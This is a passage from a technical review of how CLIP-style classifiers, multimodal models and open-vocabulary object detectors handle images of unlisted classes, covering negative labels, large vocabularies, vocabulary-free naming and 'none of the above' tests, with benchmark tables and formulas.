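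NegRefine also changes the score for images that match both a listed and a negative name. It joins the two names into one phrase and checks whether the phrase matches better than the negative name alone. For the bee, "tickseed sunflower" has a similarity of 31.9 and "bee and tickseed sunflower" has 34.4, which suggests that the bee is really there. The program does this for the five best listed names and the five best negative names, giving 25 pairs. If $t_{ij}$ is the image's similarity with the joint phrase and $n_j$ its similarity with the negative name, the additional score is

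$$S_{\text{MM}} = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{t_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{t_{ij}/\tau} + e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

The final score is $S_{\text{NegLabel}} + 2S_{\text{MM}}$. Ansari and colleagues set its threshold at 2.85, which again accepts 95% of the known images. Since $S_{\text{MM}}$ can't exceed 1, an image needs a NegLabel score of at least 0.85, compared with 0.91 before, so the change can recover only known images that scored just below the old threshold. The test is stricter for other images, because even one with a perfect NegLabel score now needs an $S_{\text{MM}}$ of at least 0.925. In one of their examples, adding a listed name raised the similarity of an unknown image by only 1.58 points, which gives an $S_{\text{MM}}$ of about 0.83. NegRefine therefore rejected the image, which the NegLabel score alone had accepted.

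The next table gives FPR95 with the 1,000 ImageNet names. "Clean" contains the images from the common test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand and confirmed as unlisted.

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 91.0% | 70.0% | 81.1% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| MCM | 32.2% | 41.0% | 57.8% | 79.3% | 52.6% |
| CLIPN | 19.1% | 30.4% | 41.6% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
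| NegLabel | 1.9% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 68.7% | 35.1% |
| CSP | 1.5% | 28.9% | 38.8% | 68.7% | 34.5% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 62.0% | 30.1% |

NegRefine improved average AUROC from NegLabel's 89.3% to 91.8%. Deleting names alone lowered average FPR95 from CSP's 34.5% to 31.9%, and changing the score alone lowered it to 31.7%, so the two changes contributed about equally.

The improvement on NINCO is the most useful evidence because many of NINCO's classes resemble listed ones. Even so, NegRefine accepted 62% of NINCO's unknown images. Negative names helped far less on NINCO than on iNaturalist, where NegLabel's FPR95 was already below 2%.

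With only ten ImageNet classes on the list, NegRefine did slightly worse than NegLabel and CSP. Ansari and colleagues explain that the known and unknown images were already easy to separate, so there was little left to correct.

### How debiased negative mining changes the estimate

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem without deciding which names are wrong. It treats the dictionary as a mixture of words relevant to some listed class and words relevant to none. If we knew how strongly an image matched the relevant words on average, we could subtract their contribution from the average over the whole dictionary.

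Let $M$ be the average of $e^{n_j/\tau}$ over the dictionary words, $M_+$ the average over the relevant ones and $\rho$ the share of words that are relevant. The average over the true negative names is then

$$M_- = \frac{M - \rho M_+}{1-\rho}$$

For example, if the overall average is 5, half the words are relevant and the relevant words average 8, then the true negative names average 2. The score uses $M_-$ instead of the uncorrected average.

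Since $\rho$ and $M_+$ are unknown for a real dictionary, the method sets $\rho$ to 0.5 and imitates relevant words by adding a small amount of noise to the vectors of the listed names. NegLabel chooses the dictionary words farthest from the list, but this method keeps 12,000 words from the densest parts of the text space because they represent the dictionary better.

The subtraction itself may have little effect. Because the noise is small, $M_+$ is almost the same as $A/K$, where $A$ is the sum of the exponentials for the $K$ listed names. If $\lambda$ is the weight given to the negative average, the score for one group of words is approximately

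$$\frac{A}{A+\lambda M_-} \approx \frac{1}{1+\frac{\lambda}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{M}{A}-\frac{\rho}{K}\right)}$$

As long as the denominator is positive, the order of the images depends only on $M/A$, as it does for the NegLabel score with the same words. The correction can still change the order once the program averages over 100 groups, but much of the improvement probably comes from choosing different words. This would also fit the paper's finding that performance is stable over a wide range of $\rho$.

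On the ImageNet test, the method lowered FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.4% to 22.4% and raised AUROC from 94.2% to 94.5%. These figures are not comparable with NegRefine's 30.1%, because the unknown images came from a different selection: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. On the selection Ansari and colleagues used, NegLabel's FPR95 was 35.1%.

The selection also makes the improvement hard to interpret. On iNaturalist, the cleanest collection, FPR95 fell only from 1.9% to 1.8%. On Places it fell from 35.6% to 32.1%, but so many of those images show a listed class that even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 57%. Both methods' rates are well below that, so they must be rejecting many images they should accept, and the newer method may be rejecting more of them.

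### Does choosing negative names assume knowledge of the unknown?

A researcher who knows that the unknown test images show plants could add plant names to the negative list and get an excellent result. Miyai and colleagues say that writing simple negative prompts by hand is "forbidden" in OOD detection, even when it improves the benchmark score. They reason that an unknown input can be anything outside the listed classes, so prompts that fit one test may fail on the next.

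They contrast this with inspecting industrial products for damage, where researchers routinely write their own phrases, such as "a damaged bottle", that cover much of what can go wrong. No short phrase covers unlisted classes in the same way. CLIP processes even "none of the above" like any other text, giving it a vector that may or may not be close to those of unlisted things. Larger models that answer questions in words can interpret the option, but in tests that Miyai and colleagues describe, whether it helped depended on the model.

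Taking names from a dictionary avoids the most obvious form of cheating, because nobody picks the words to suit the test. But the dictionary may contain the names of the unknown classes. The table gives NegLabel's FPR95 with different sources of words, as reported in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*.

| Source of negative names | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
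|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% |
| 70,000 words from a part-of-speech collection | 3.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.1% |
| Common English words | 65.4% | 24.2% | 34.8% | 67.8% |

With common words as negative names, NegLabel accepted 65% of the iNaturalist images, twice as many as MCM, which uses no negative names. The results for the two collections of scenes hardly changed. A plausible explanation is that the iNaturalist images show plants, and many plant names are in WordNet but not in a list of common words, whereas words for scenes are common in both.

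In the test by Ansari and colleagues, NegLabel's average FPR95 was 4.3 percentage points lower than CLIPN's, but its lead on iNaturalist accounts for all of that difference. CLIPN did slightly better on NINCO. NegLabel's advantage therefore seems to depend on having suitable words for the unknown images.

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, so the problem is greater when researchers list some ImageNet classes and treat others as unknown. The exact name of an unknown class may then be among the candidates, although the distance rule will discard it if it is too close to the listed names. A stricter test would choose the source of words in advance and report results separately for unknown classes whose names appear in that source and for those whose names don't.

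Outside a benchmark, users can fairly use what they know about likely unknown inputs. Someone who runs a wildlife camera with the list "dog, cat, horse" may know that raccoons live nearby, and should add "raccoon" as a negative name. The rule against handwritten names applies to claims about unknown images in general. To make such a claim, the camera's owner still needs a test with animals that nobody thought to add.

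## Whether naming everything removes the unknown class

A negative name helps only if a person, a program or a dictionary supplied it. An open-vocabulary model accepts any class name, so if a user listed every class there is, no image could show an unlisted one. Miller and colleagues accept that the open-set problem would disappear "in theory" if the list contained every possible label.

This argument needs a complete list of names and a model that stays accurate when choosing from it. Either condition can fail without the other. A biologist could list every species of bird, and the model might still confuse them. Or a model could choose perfectly among a million names but have no name for a gadget released yesterday.

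### Can a list cover everything?

A complete list is easy to write if its names can be as broad as we like. Under the list-based definition, an image is known if some name on the list covers its class, and "thing" covers every class. A program with only that name on its list would always be right, but its answers would be useless. Adding "thing" to "dog, cat, horse" isn't much better, because "thing" also covers dogs and CLIP often matches broad names poorly. So the list has to name everything at roughly the level of detail the user cares about.

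*What's in a Name?* (2023) used 68,000 noun concepts from WordNet and describes them as enough for most objects a person would typically encounter. *Vocabulary-free Image Classification* (Conti, Fini and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of English concepts at close to four million, based on the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. Many of those are probably too abstract or obscure to matter to most users. But even ImageNet-21K, one of the largest collections for image classification, has about 200 times fewer classes than BabelNet has English concepts.

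Naming everything is easier when the subject is narrow. *What's in a Name?* also took 11,000 bird names from Wikipedia, about as many as there are living bird species. That list may be nearly complete for photographs of birds, but not for a garden camera that also records squirrels.

A list of names that looks complete to one person can still miss things that another would name in the same picture. In *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations* (2019), annotators clicked on objects in photographs and typed whatever name they liked. This produced 4,020 classes, some of which were missing from the fixed lists of earlier datasets and others more specific than the names on those lists. A single annotator named 7.5 classes per image on average, and five together named up to 19.7.

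New classes also keep appearing. Ren and colleagues give new diseases in medicine and new products in online shops as examples. Somebody would have to keep adding names, and each new class would be unlisted until they did.

### How accuracy changes as the list grows

If we keep the images fixed and add names that are wrong for all of them, the accuracy of any model that picks the best match can't rise, because the right name now has to match better than the new names as well as the old ones. The question is how much accuracy the model loses.

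Ren and colleagues measured this in 2022. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five, such as insects or flowers. They first classified the images of each group using only its own five names. Then they merged the groups one at a time, adding both the names and the images, until all 100 classes were in play. They call the average accuracy over all these steps extensibility:

$$\text{Acc-E} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Acc}\left(V_{s_1}\cup\dots\cup V_{s_i}\right)$$

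Here $N$ is the number of groups, $V_{s_i}$ is the $i$-th group in the order $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is an average over many random orders.

The table compares extensibility with the average accuracy within single groups. RN101 is a CLIP model with a conventional image encoder. The two ViT models use transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. ViT-B/16 uses smaller patches than the other ViT model. The ImageNet test had 13 groups of 20 classes.

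| CLIP model | CIFAR-100, single groups | CIFAR-100, extensibility | ImageNet, single groups | ImageNet, extensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN101 | 68.3% | 55.4% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.0% | 69.6% | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.7% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 81.1% |

Ren and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy from 68.3% to 55.4% as the effect of going from five names to 100. But 55.4% is an average that includes the early steps, when the list was still short, so accuracy with all 100 names must have been lower.

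They define a second measure, stability, in which the images stay the same and only the names are added. For each group, they average the accuracy on its images as the other 19 groups of names join the list, and then average over the groups. RN101 scored 54.9%, almost the same as its extensibility. The two measures have to agree closely when the groups are of equal size, because extensibility is then

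$$\text{Acc-E} = \frac{\text{Acc-C} + (N-1)\,\text{Acc-S}}{N}$$

where Acc-C is the average accuracy within single groups and Acc-S is stability. For RN101 this gives 55.6%, close to the reported 55.4%. The two results are therefore the same finding measured twice.

The loss in accuracy varied widely between groups. ViT-B/32 classified 81.2% of the insect images correctly with only the five insect names, and 57.0% with the other 95 names added. The average loss over the 19 additions was 0.53 percentage points for flowers and 21.08 for medium-sized mammals.

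A user who wants only the five insects might add the other 95 names to catch everything else. In every insect image that went from right to wrong, the correct name still scores higher than the other four insects, so the top-scoring name must be a non-insect. The program would therefore reject at least 24% of all insect images, even though it named them correctly with the five-name list. For a user who wants only flowers, adding the other 95 names would do almost no harm. Methods such as NegLabel avoid some of this loss by choosing negative names far from those on the user's list, but a complete vocabulary must include the close ones too.

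A list that names everything also includes the names that lower accuracy the most. Ren and colleagues searched WordNet for the three nouns that would most reduce CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and found "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae". Adding them lowered accuracy by 52.7 percentage points. They conclude that CLIP represents abstract words poorly, which may be true, but two of the words also fit some of the images. Equidae is the horse family, and horses are one of the ten classes. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide, so "bitmap" is a fair description of it. The drop comes partly from CLIP's mistakes and partly from listing names that describe the same image in different ways.

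### Why the extra names win

Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to how close together CLIP's similarities are. On CIFAR-100, the average similarity between an image and its right name was only 0.26, against 0.20 over all pairs of images and names. The right name's similarity exceeded the best wrong name's by a median of 0.005. At CLIP's usual temperature, that difference gives the right name a softmax share only 1.65 times the wrong name's, and a new name that matches slightly better than the right one becomes the prediction.

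They trace the small leads to crowded text vectors. To measure crowding, they take pairs of class names and compute

$$\ell_{\text{uniform-T}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\|t_i - t_j\|^2}$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the text vectors of two names. The result is zero if all the vectors are identical and becomes more negative as they spread out. ViT-B/16 scored −0.97. SLIP and DeCLIP, two related models whose training adds further learning tasks to CLIP's matching of images with captions, scored −2.86 and −2.96.

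If crowding were the main cause, these two models should lose much less accuracy as the list grows. DeCLIP lost 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.4 for the CLIP model with the same type of image encoder. SLIP lost 12.8, compared with 7.1 for its CLIP counterpart. SLIP had less training data, which may outweigh the benefit of its better-spread text vectors. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the crowding explanation but gives it little support, so the cause of the small leads is less well established than the leads themselves.

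### Adding names from WordNet

CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes. Miller and colleagues started from the 1,000 ImageNet names and added more from the bottom of the WordNet hierarchy, choosing names that share a grandparent with an ImageNet class but not a parent. They repeated the test with ten random selections.

As the list grew, the models became less accurate on the ImageNet images and worse at rejecting images whose own name was missing. A full vocabulary would also contain the closest relatives, which Miller and colleagues left out, so it might hurt performance more than the lists they tested.

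Conti and colleagues came closest to naming everything. They gave a larger CLIP model either 117,000 names from WordNet or 234,000 English words, and used it to classify images from ten datasets, including foods, pets, flowers, cars and satellite photographs. For comparison, they ran the model with only the right names for each dataset.

Ordinary accuracy would not work, because a correct answer might use a different word from the dataset's label. Cluster accuracy instead groups the images by the name the model gave them and matches these groups to the true classes. If a model calls every cassowary "Casuarius", it gets full marks. The second measure in the table, word overlap, divides the number of words the answer shares with the label by the number of distinct words across the two, so "Casuarius" scores zero.

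| Names available to CLIP | Cluster accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The right names for each dataset | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| 117,000 WordNet names | 32.6% | 9.1% |
| 234,000 English words | 30.4% | 5.9% |

Neither measure separates mistakes from differences in wording or detail. If the model labels half the pictures of a dish with one name and half with a synonym, cluster accuracy falls even though both names are correct. The true loss is therefore probably smaller than the loss shown in the table. Still, cluster accuracy on the pet photographs fell from 88.0% to 52.0% with the WordNet names. The drop was again smallest for flowers, from 78.0% to 58.3%.

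The lists also didn't cover all the images, even though more than 100,000 names were already too many for CLIP to choose from reliably. On a dataset of car models, cluster accuracy fell from 76.5% to 18.6% with the WordNet names, probably because WordNet has few names for individual car models.

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2022 or earlier, Conti and colleagues published in 2023, and Miller and colleagues published in 2024. In the CIFAR-100 test, the better CLIP models lost less accuracy than RN101, and current encoders may lose even less. Some loss is unavoidable unless a model ranks the right name above every possible competitor, but a user can't determine from these older results how large the loss is for a 2026 encoder. The user can measure it by classifying the same labelled images with the short list and with the long one.

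### Letting the model find the name

If CLIP can't choose well from 100,000 names, a program can first narrow them down for each image. Conti and colleagues call this task vocabulary-free image classification. The system receives an image but no list, and has to name what the image shows.

Their method, CaSED, uses a database of 54.8 million captions and CLIP without further training. For each image, it retrieves the ten captions whose text vectors are most similar to the image vector. It then extracts possible class names from them by removing common words and keeping suitable parts of speech. In their example, one caption describes a cassowary as a hidden gem of the animal kingdom, so the candidates include "gem" as well as "cassowary", "bird", "fowl" and "animal".

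CaSED scores each candidate $c$ in two ways. It computes the similarity $s^v_c$ between the candidate and the image, and the similarity $s^t_c$ between the candidate and the average vector of the ten captions. The second comparison is between texts, so the modality gap does not affect it. The final score is

$$s_c = 0.7\,\sigma(s^v_c) + 0.3\,\sigma(s^t_c)$$

where $\sigma$ is the softmax over the candidates. "Gem" should score low on both parts, since it matches neither the picture nor most of the captions.

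CaSED reached a cluster accuracy of 43.1% and a word overlap of 17.7%, both higher than CLIP with either of the long lists. Conti and colleagues also prompted BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images in words, to name the object. Its larger version reached 38.7% and 16.0%. All these results were far below the 69% that CLIP achieved with the right names, so knowing the list in advance helps a great deal.

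CaSED still has a vocabulary, made up of the names in its captions, and it can never answer with a name that appears in none of them. With a database of 2.8 million captions, cluster accuracy was 34.2%, and with a different one of 10.3 million it was 44.0%, slightly better than with all 54.8 million. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a general database may not suit specialised subjects, and that without knowing the classes it is hard to predict how well a given database will work.

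Later work applies the idea to semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel of an image a class. *Vocabulary-free Image Classification and Semantic Segmentation* (Conti, Fini and colleagues, 2024) covers both tasks. *TAG* (2024) divides an image into segments and looks up the closest sentence in a database for each one. *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a vision-language model to recognise the objects and generate their names. It describes the possible classes as any concept the model has learned. The classes are therefore limited by the model's training instead of a user's list, and a gadget released after training may again have no name.

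### Is it one of mine?

A user with the list "dog, cat, horse" only needs to know whether each image shows a dog, a cat, a horse or something else. A vocabulary-free system can label a photograph "wolf", but someone still has to compare "wolf" with the list.

Let $w$ be the name the system found and $C(w)$ the set of classes it covers. If $w$ is correct, the image is known when the listed names cover all of $C(w)$ and unknown when they cover none of it. When they cover only part of it, the name alone isn't enough to tell whether the image is known. The table applies this to the list "cassowary, flamingo, pelican".

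| Name found | Relation to the list | Status of the image |
|---|---|---|
| cassowary | the same word | known |
| Casuarius | the scientific name for cassowaries | known |
| southern cassowary | a kind of cassowary | known |
| bird | broader than all three names | undecided |
| rhea | a different bird | unknown |

A program that looks for the exact word would accept only the first row. It would reject "Casuarius", although Conti and colleagues report that CaSED can use both names for different images of the same class. They also note that CaSED may call a cassowary a bird, and suggest that future systems take the user's needs into account, which in practice means bringing back the user's list.

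The program could instead compare text vectors and pick the listed name closest to the one it found. Conti and colleagues tried something similar in a preliminary experiment. They averaged the vectors of the ten retrieved captions and counted the result as correct if the nearest class name in the dataset was the right one. It was correct for 60.5% of the images, compared with 67.2% when CLIP compared the image with the class names directly. With captions written by BLIP-2, the figure was 43.1%.

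But one of the listed names is always nearest, so the program would match "rhea" to "cassowary" or another listed name, just as CLIP matches a raccoon to "dog". To reject "rhea", the program needs a threshold for how similar two names have to be. Such a threshold may be hard to find, because the text vectors for two different birds can be closer together than those for the scientific and common names of the same bird.

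A language model is better suited to the comparison because it can answer whether a rhea is a kind of cassowary without seeing the image. NegRefine already uses one in a similar way. The user can also see why the program rejected an image by reading the name it found, which a similarity score doesn't allow. The "bird" row would still require checking the image again.

The system can correctly accept or reject an image even when it gets the name wrong. If a user lists "dog" but not "wolf" or "coyote", a system that labels a wolf "coyote" still correctly rejects it, but one that labels it "husky" wrongly accepts it as a dog. CaSED's cluster accuracy of 43.1% therefore doesn't measure how often this procedure would accept or reject correctly. Conti and colleagues evaluated the names, and their test had no images from unlisted classes to reject.

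Photographs with several objects cause another problem. If the system returns only "bicycle" for a photograph of a cyclist with a dog in the background, it will miss the dog, even for a user who wants every dog. The system would have to name everything in the image, which can mean more than a dozen names, judging by the free-form annotations from 2019.

### Multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed

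Multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, can do the naming and the comparison in one step. The user gives the model an image and the list, and asks which name fits. Unlike CLIP, the model can output "none of these" instead of the closest name.

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models say when none of the listed answers is right. They took multiple-choice questions about images from MMBench and deleted the right option from each. They removed questions that would have had only one option left, and questions in which a remaining option was too close to the deleted one. For example, if "friends" was the deleted answer to a question about how two people are related, "colleagues" might still be defensible. This left 820 questions of 18 types, from recognising scenes and actions to reading text and judging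 emotions.

The design closely resembles the deletion test for CLIP, with the options as the vocabulary. A model passes if it responds that none of the options is right or that it can't answer, or if it gives, in its own words, an answer similar to the deleted one. GPT-3.5, another language model, graded the replies that simple text matching couldn't. The test presented each question several times with the options in a different order, and the model had to pass every time.

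A model that always declined to answer would pass all 820 questions. Miyai and colleagues therefore also asked each question with the right option present. Their main measure, dual accuracy, is the share of questions that the model gets right in both forms. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 ordinary questions and declines 70 of them when the right option is missing. Its dual accuracy is then between 50% and 70%, depending on how many of those 70 are also among the 80.

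Miyai and colleagues compared three ways of asking. The basic version gave the model only the question and its options. The second included "None of the above" among the options. The third told the model to answer "None of the above" if all the options were incorrect. The table gives dual accuracy for six of the seven models. The first column of figures is accuracy on ordinary questions with a prompt designed to maximize it, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

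| Model | Ordinary questions | Basic version | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 68.5% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 76.7% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

Without any help, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM almost always picked a wrong option when the right one was missing, even though they answered more than 70% of the ordinary questions correctly. A model that is able to answer "none of these" may therefore almost never do so. The seventh model, Gemini-Pro, reached 40.1% with the extra option and 44.6% with the instruction.

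### What offering "none of the above" changes

The extra option raised LLaVA-1.5 from 0.6% to 38.8% but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 53.2% to 29.9%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-NeXT learned not to pick "None of the above" because it was the right answer to few multiple-choice questions in the training data. The fall may instead come from another instruction in this version, which told the models to reply with only the letter of an option. In earlier trials, they had found that this wording made models much worse at declining.

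The instruction made models decline more often, including when they shouldn't. CogVLM answered "None of the above" even to most ordinary questions, which is why its dual accuracy was only 3.8%. A rejection threshold involves the same trade-off, but a user can adjust it in small steps. A user who rewords a prompt can't predict whether the model will decline more or less often, or by how much.

Training helped more than prompting. Miyai and colleagues trained the two LLaVA-NeXT models further on 10,000 examples. A fifth of these had no correct option, and another fifth paired a question with an unrelated image. Dual accuracy rose to 47.6% for the smaller model and 63.8% for the larger one. When they increased the share of unanswerable questions, the models got better at declining to answer them but worse at ordinary questions.

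Plausible wrong options made questions much harder to decline. Miyai and colleagues also built questions whose options came from a different question, so none made sense. After training on ordinary questions and questions with the right answer removed, LLaVA-NeXT-34B declined 96.4% of the nonsensical questions, but only 73.9% of those whose remaining options were plausible. CLIP also has more trouble rejecting an image when a listed name is close to the image's true class.

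These scores date from March 2024 and are not a reliable estimate for current multimodal models, which have improved a great deal since. However, better results on ordinary questions would not be enough to show that the problem has gone. Across the seven models, those that did better on ordinary questions also tended to be better at declining in the basic version and with the instruction, but the relationship was weak with the extra option.

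The test also differs from classification with a long list. Its questions have only a few options, and many ask about relations or emotions, where a wrong option is less clearly wrong than a wrong animal name would be. A model could score higher than this when the classes are "dog, cat, horse" and lower when there are 1,000 names.

It is therefore unclear whether the latest models reliably reject unlisted classes. A user can test this for their own list by taking a few hundred labelled images and, with the exact prompt they plan to use, asking about each image twice, once with all the names and once without the correct one. They can then count how often the model is right both times. They should also include images of things they never intended to list, since deleting a name tests only classes that somebody thought of.

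## Unlisted objects in detection and segmentation

In the tests so far, the model gave one answer per image. An object detector instead draws a box around each object it finds and names it, so it may have to handle listed and unlisted objects in the same photograph. In the example of the cyclist with a dog in the background, a detector with only "dog" on its list should box the dog. Whether it should ignore the bicycle or mark it as unknown depends on what the user needs.

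### From a region to a name

*Test-time Vocabulary Adaptation for Language-driven Object Detection* (2025) describes how most open-vocabulary detectors work. A region proposal network suggests boxes that may contain an object and computes a vector for each one. In training, the detector learns to make these vectors similar to CLIP's text vectors for the objects' names, while the text encoder stays fixed. At test time, the detector gives each region the listed name with the highest similarity:

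$$y_n = \arg\max_{c \in V}\; t_c \cdot z_n$$

Here $z_n$ is the vector of region $n$, $t_c$ is the text vector of name $c$ and $V$ is the user's vocabulary.

On its own, this rule would give every proposed box a listed name, even a box that contains only bare road. Most detectors therefore add a "background" entry. Miller and colleagues report that this entry is usually a vector of zeros, although the detector ViLD uses the word "background" and another, OV-DETR, has no such entry.

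The dot product of any region vector with a vector of zeros is zero. If the detector uses a softmax and the region has similarities $s_1, \dots, s_K$ with the listed names, the background's share is

$$p_{\text{background}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

A region is therefore classified as background only when its similarity to every listed name is negative. The zero vector acts as a threshold fixed at zero and doesn't describe empty regions. Training has to push the similarities below zero for regions without a labelled object.

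### Two meanings of "background"

A training region normally counts as background if it overlaps no labelled object. It may show a bare wall or a lamp that nobody labelled. The same ambiguity arises when someone uses the detector, for example if the list is "car, person, bicycle" and a sofa has fallen onto the road. The table uses invented similarities and a temperature of 0.01.

| Region | car | person | bicycle | Background's share | Output |
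|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare road | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 93% | background |
| Sofa unlike any listed class | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 83% | background |
| Sofa that resembles a car | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 2% | "car" |

Neither row for the sofa gives the output "unknown". The second row is fine for someone searching an archive for pictures of cars, because the program should discard the sofa anyway. But the software of a self-driving car has to detect anything on the road, including objects it has no name for. If it relied on this detector alone, it would miss the sofa in the second row. In the third row, it would at least register an obstacle in the right place, though with the wrong label. Likewise, a household robot told to fetch a cup has to avoid knocking over the vase beside it, whether or not it can name the vase.

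A detector can also miss an object because of its position in the image. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to insert objects at many positions in street photographs, producing 2,000 versions of each selected scene. Misses clustered in certain areas. In one scene, objects in the lower right corner were extremely hard to detect, while another scene had areas where the detectors missed nothing. Generated objects may differ from real ones, but the clusters suggest that a detector can miss an object for reasons other than the list of names.

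### Asking only for absent classes

Miller and colleagues adapted their deletion test to seven detectors, using 4,952 photographs from MS-COCO with labels for 80 classes. They ran each detector on each photograph twice, first with all 80 names and then without the names of the classes labelled in that photograph. If the labels were "person" and "bicycle", the detector got the other 78 names on the second run, and every box it returned under one of them counted as an error.

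The table gives the correct detections from the run with all the names and the false detections from the run with only absent classes. Its precision and recall figures use the rejection score that worked best for each detector.

| Detector | Correct detections | False detections | False detections per image | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLDet | 14,751 | 112,923 | 23 | 21.9% | 48.5% |
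| OVR-CNN | 13,544 | 190,146 | 38 | 15.3% | 43.6% |
| RegionCLIP | 15,741 | 493,940 | 100 | 9.9% | 40.9% |
| ViLD | 16,011 | 1,485,600 | 300 | 8.4% | 16.3% |
| Detic | 14,670 | 495,200 | 100 | 8.1% | 42.2% |
| CORA | 13,763 | 495,200 | 100 | 8.1% | 24.7% |
| OV-DETR | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 300 | 5.9% | 47.3% |

The counts of false detections look worse than they are. Four of the detectors returned exactly 100 or 300 boxes per image, which suggests a fixed limit. Miller and colleagues set no minimum score, so the totals include many boxes that even a low threshold would remove. They warn against judging a detector by these counts alone.

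Precision was still low, even though it takes the scores into account. Judging from the figures, a threshold low enough to keep 95% of OV-DETR's correct detections also lets through about 240,000 false ones, or 48 per image. That threshold rejects 84% of the false detections, but the rest still outnumber the correct ones by sixteen to one. VLDet, the best of the seven, lets through about ten false detections per image.

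These numbers also show that AUROC can be misleading for detectors. With the best score for each detector, AUROC ranged from 92.8% to 97.4%, far above CLIP's 79.7% in the test on whole images. Yet CLIP's precision at 95% recall was 46.2%, more than twice that of any detector. Among the seven detectors, OV-DETR had the highest AUROC but the lowest precision, and the opposite was true of VLDet.

With stricter thresholds, the detectors did better than the classifiers. At 95% precision, they kept 16% to 49% of their correct detections, while the classifiers kept at most 11% of their correct answers. Miller and colleagues explain that the classifiers give some wrong answers very high scores, while the detectors give low scores to many correct detections. A user who raises the threshold until false detections are rare will therefore lose more than half of the objects the detector had found. The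 detectors also missed many objects before the threshold was raised. Even ViLD, which had the most correct detections, made only 16,011 for 36,781 labelled objects.

A detector can be good at finding listed objects but bad at rejecting others. The usual measure for listed objects is mean average precision (mAP), where a correct box must have the right name and overlap the labelled box enough. ViLD had the highest mAP of the seven detectors, 46.4%, but was the worst at ranking correct detections above false ones.

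The test doesn't separate the two meanings of background either. A detector that labels a lamp "vase" has mistaken an unlisted object for a listed one, while a detector that labels a bare wall "vase" has detected an object where there is none. The test counts each as a false detection, so the results don't show how many unlisted objects the detectors mislabelled. They also don't show how many the detectors missed, because ignoring the lamp doesn't count as an error.

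### Negative entries in a detector

Miller and colleagues also gave the detectors random strings and random vectors as negative entries, as they had with the classifiers. The table shows some of the results, with false detections rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Detector | Added entries | Correct detections | False detections | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | none | 15,818 | 1,486,000 | 43.0% |
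| OV-DETR | 100 strings | 13,433 | 239,000 | 40.1% |
| OV-DETR | 100 vectors | 14,699 | 356,000 | 42.6% |
| RegionCLIP | none | 15,752 | 494,000 | 44.6% |
| RegionCLIP | 5 vectors | 8,828 | 5,000 | 27.0% |
| VLDet | none | 14,751 | 113,000 | 40.6% |
| VLDet | 5 vectors | 8,464 | 1,000 | 25.8% |
| Detic | none | 14,670 | 495,000 | 39.1% |
| Detic | 5 vectors | 10,070 | 6,000 | 30.6% |
| Detic | 100 vectors | 371 | 0 | 0.7% |
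| ViLD | none | 16,011 | 1,486,000 | 46.4% |
| ViLD | 100 vectors | 16,019 | 1,479,000 | 46.4% |

For OV-DETR, 100 random vectors removed 76% of the false detections and only 7% of the correct ones. For RegionCLIP, VLDet and Detic, five vectors removed nearly all the false detections, but also 31% to 44% of the correct ones. ViLD's results hardly changed.

OV-DETR was the only detector without a background entry, so the random vectors may have served as one. This could explain why it gained, but not why other detectors lost so much. Those losses might have occurred because the random vectors, which imitate the average of the listed names, lie close to many listed objects at once. But the same procedure produced the vectors for ViLD, where they had almost no effect.

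Miller and colleagues found nothing in how the detectors were built and trained that clearly explained their different responses to negative entries. RegionCLIP, VLDet and Detic all learn from extra images with automatically labelled regions, but this doesn't obviously explain their sensitivity. ViLD and CORA rely heavily on CLIP's image features and responded poorly, as CLIP itself had. OV-DETR also uses those features in training, yet it responded best. Without an explanation, nobody can predict how negative entries will affect a new detector, so a user has to test them on labelled images first.

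Random strings were less risky. With 100 of them, RegionCLIP's false detections fell from 494,000 to 154,000, while its mAP fell only from 44.6% to 44.0%. Its precision at 95% recall was still just 17.5%.

### An explicit "unknown" output

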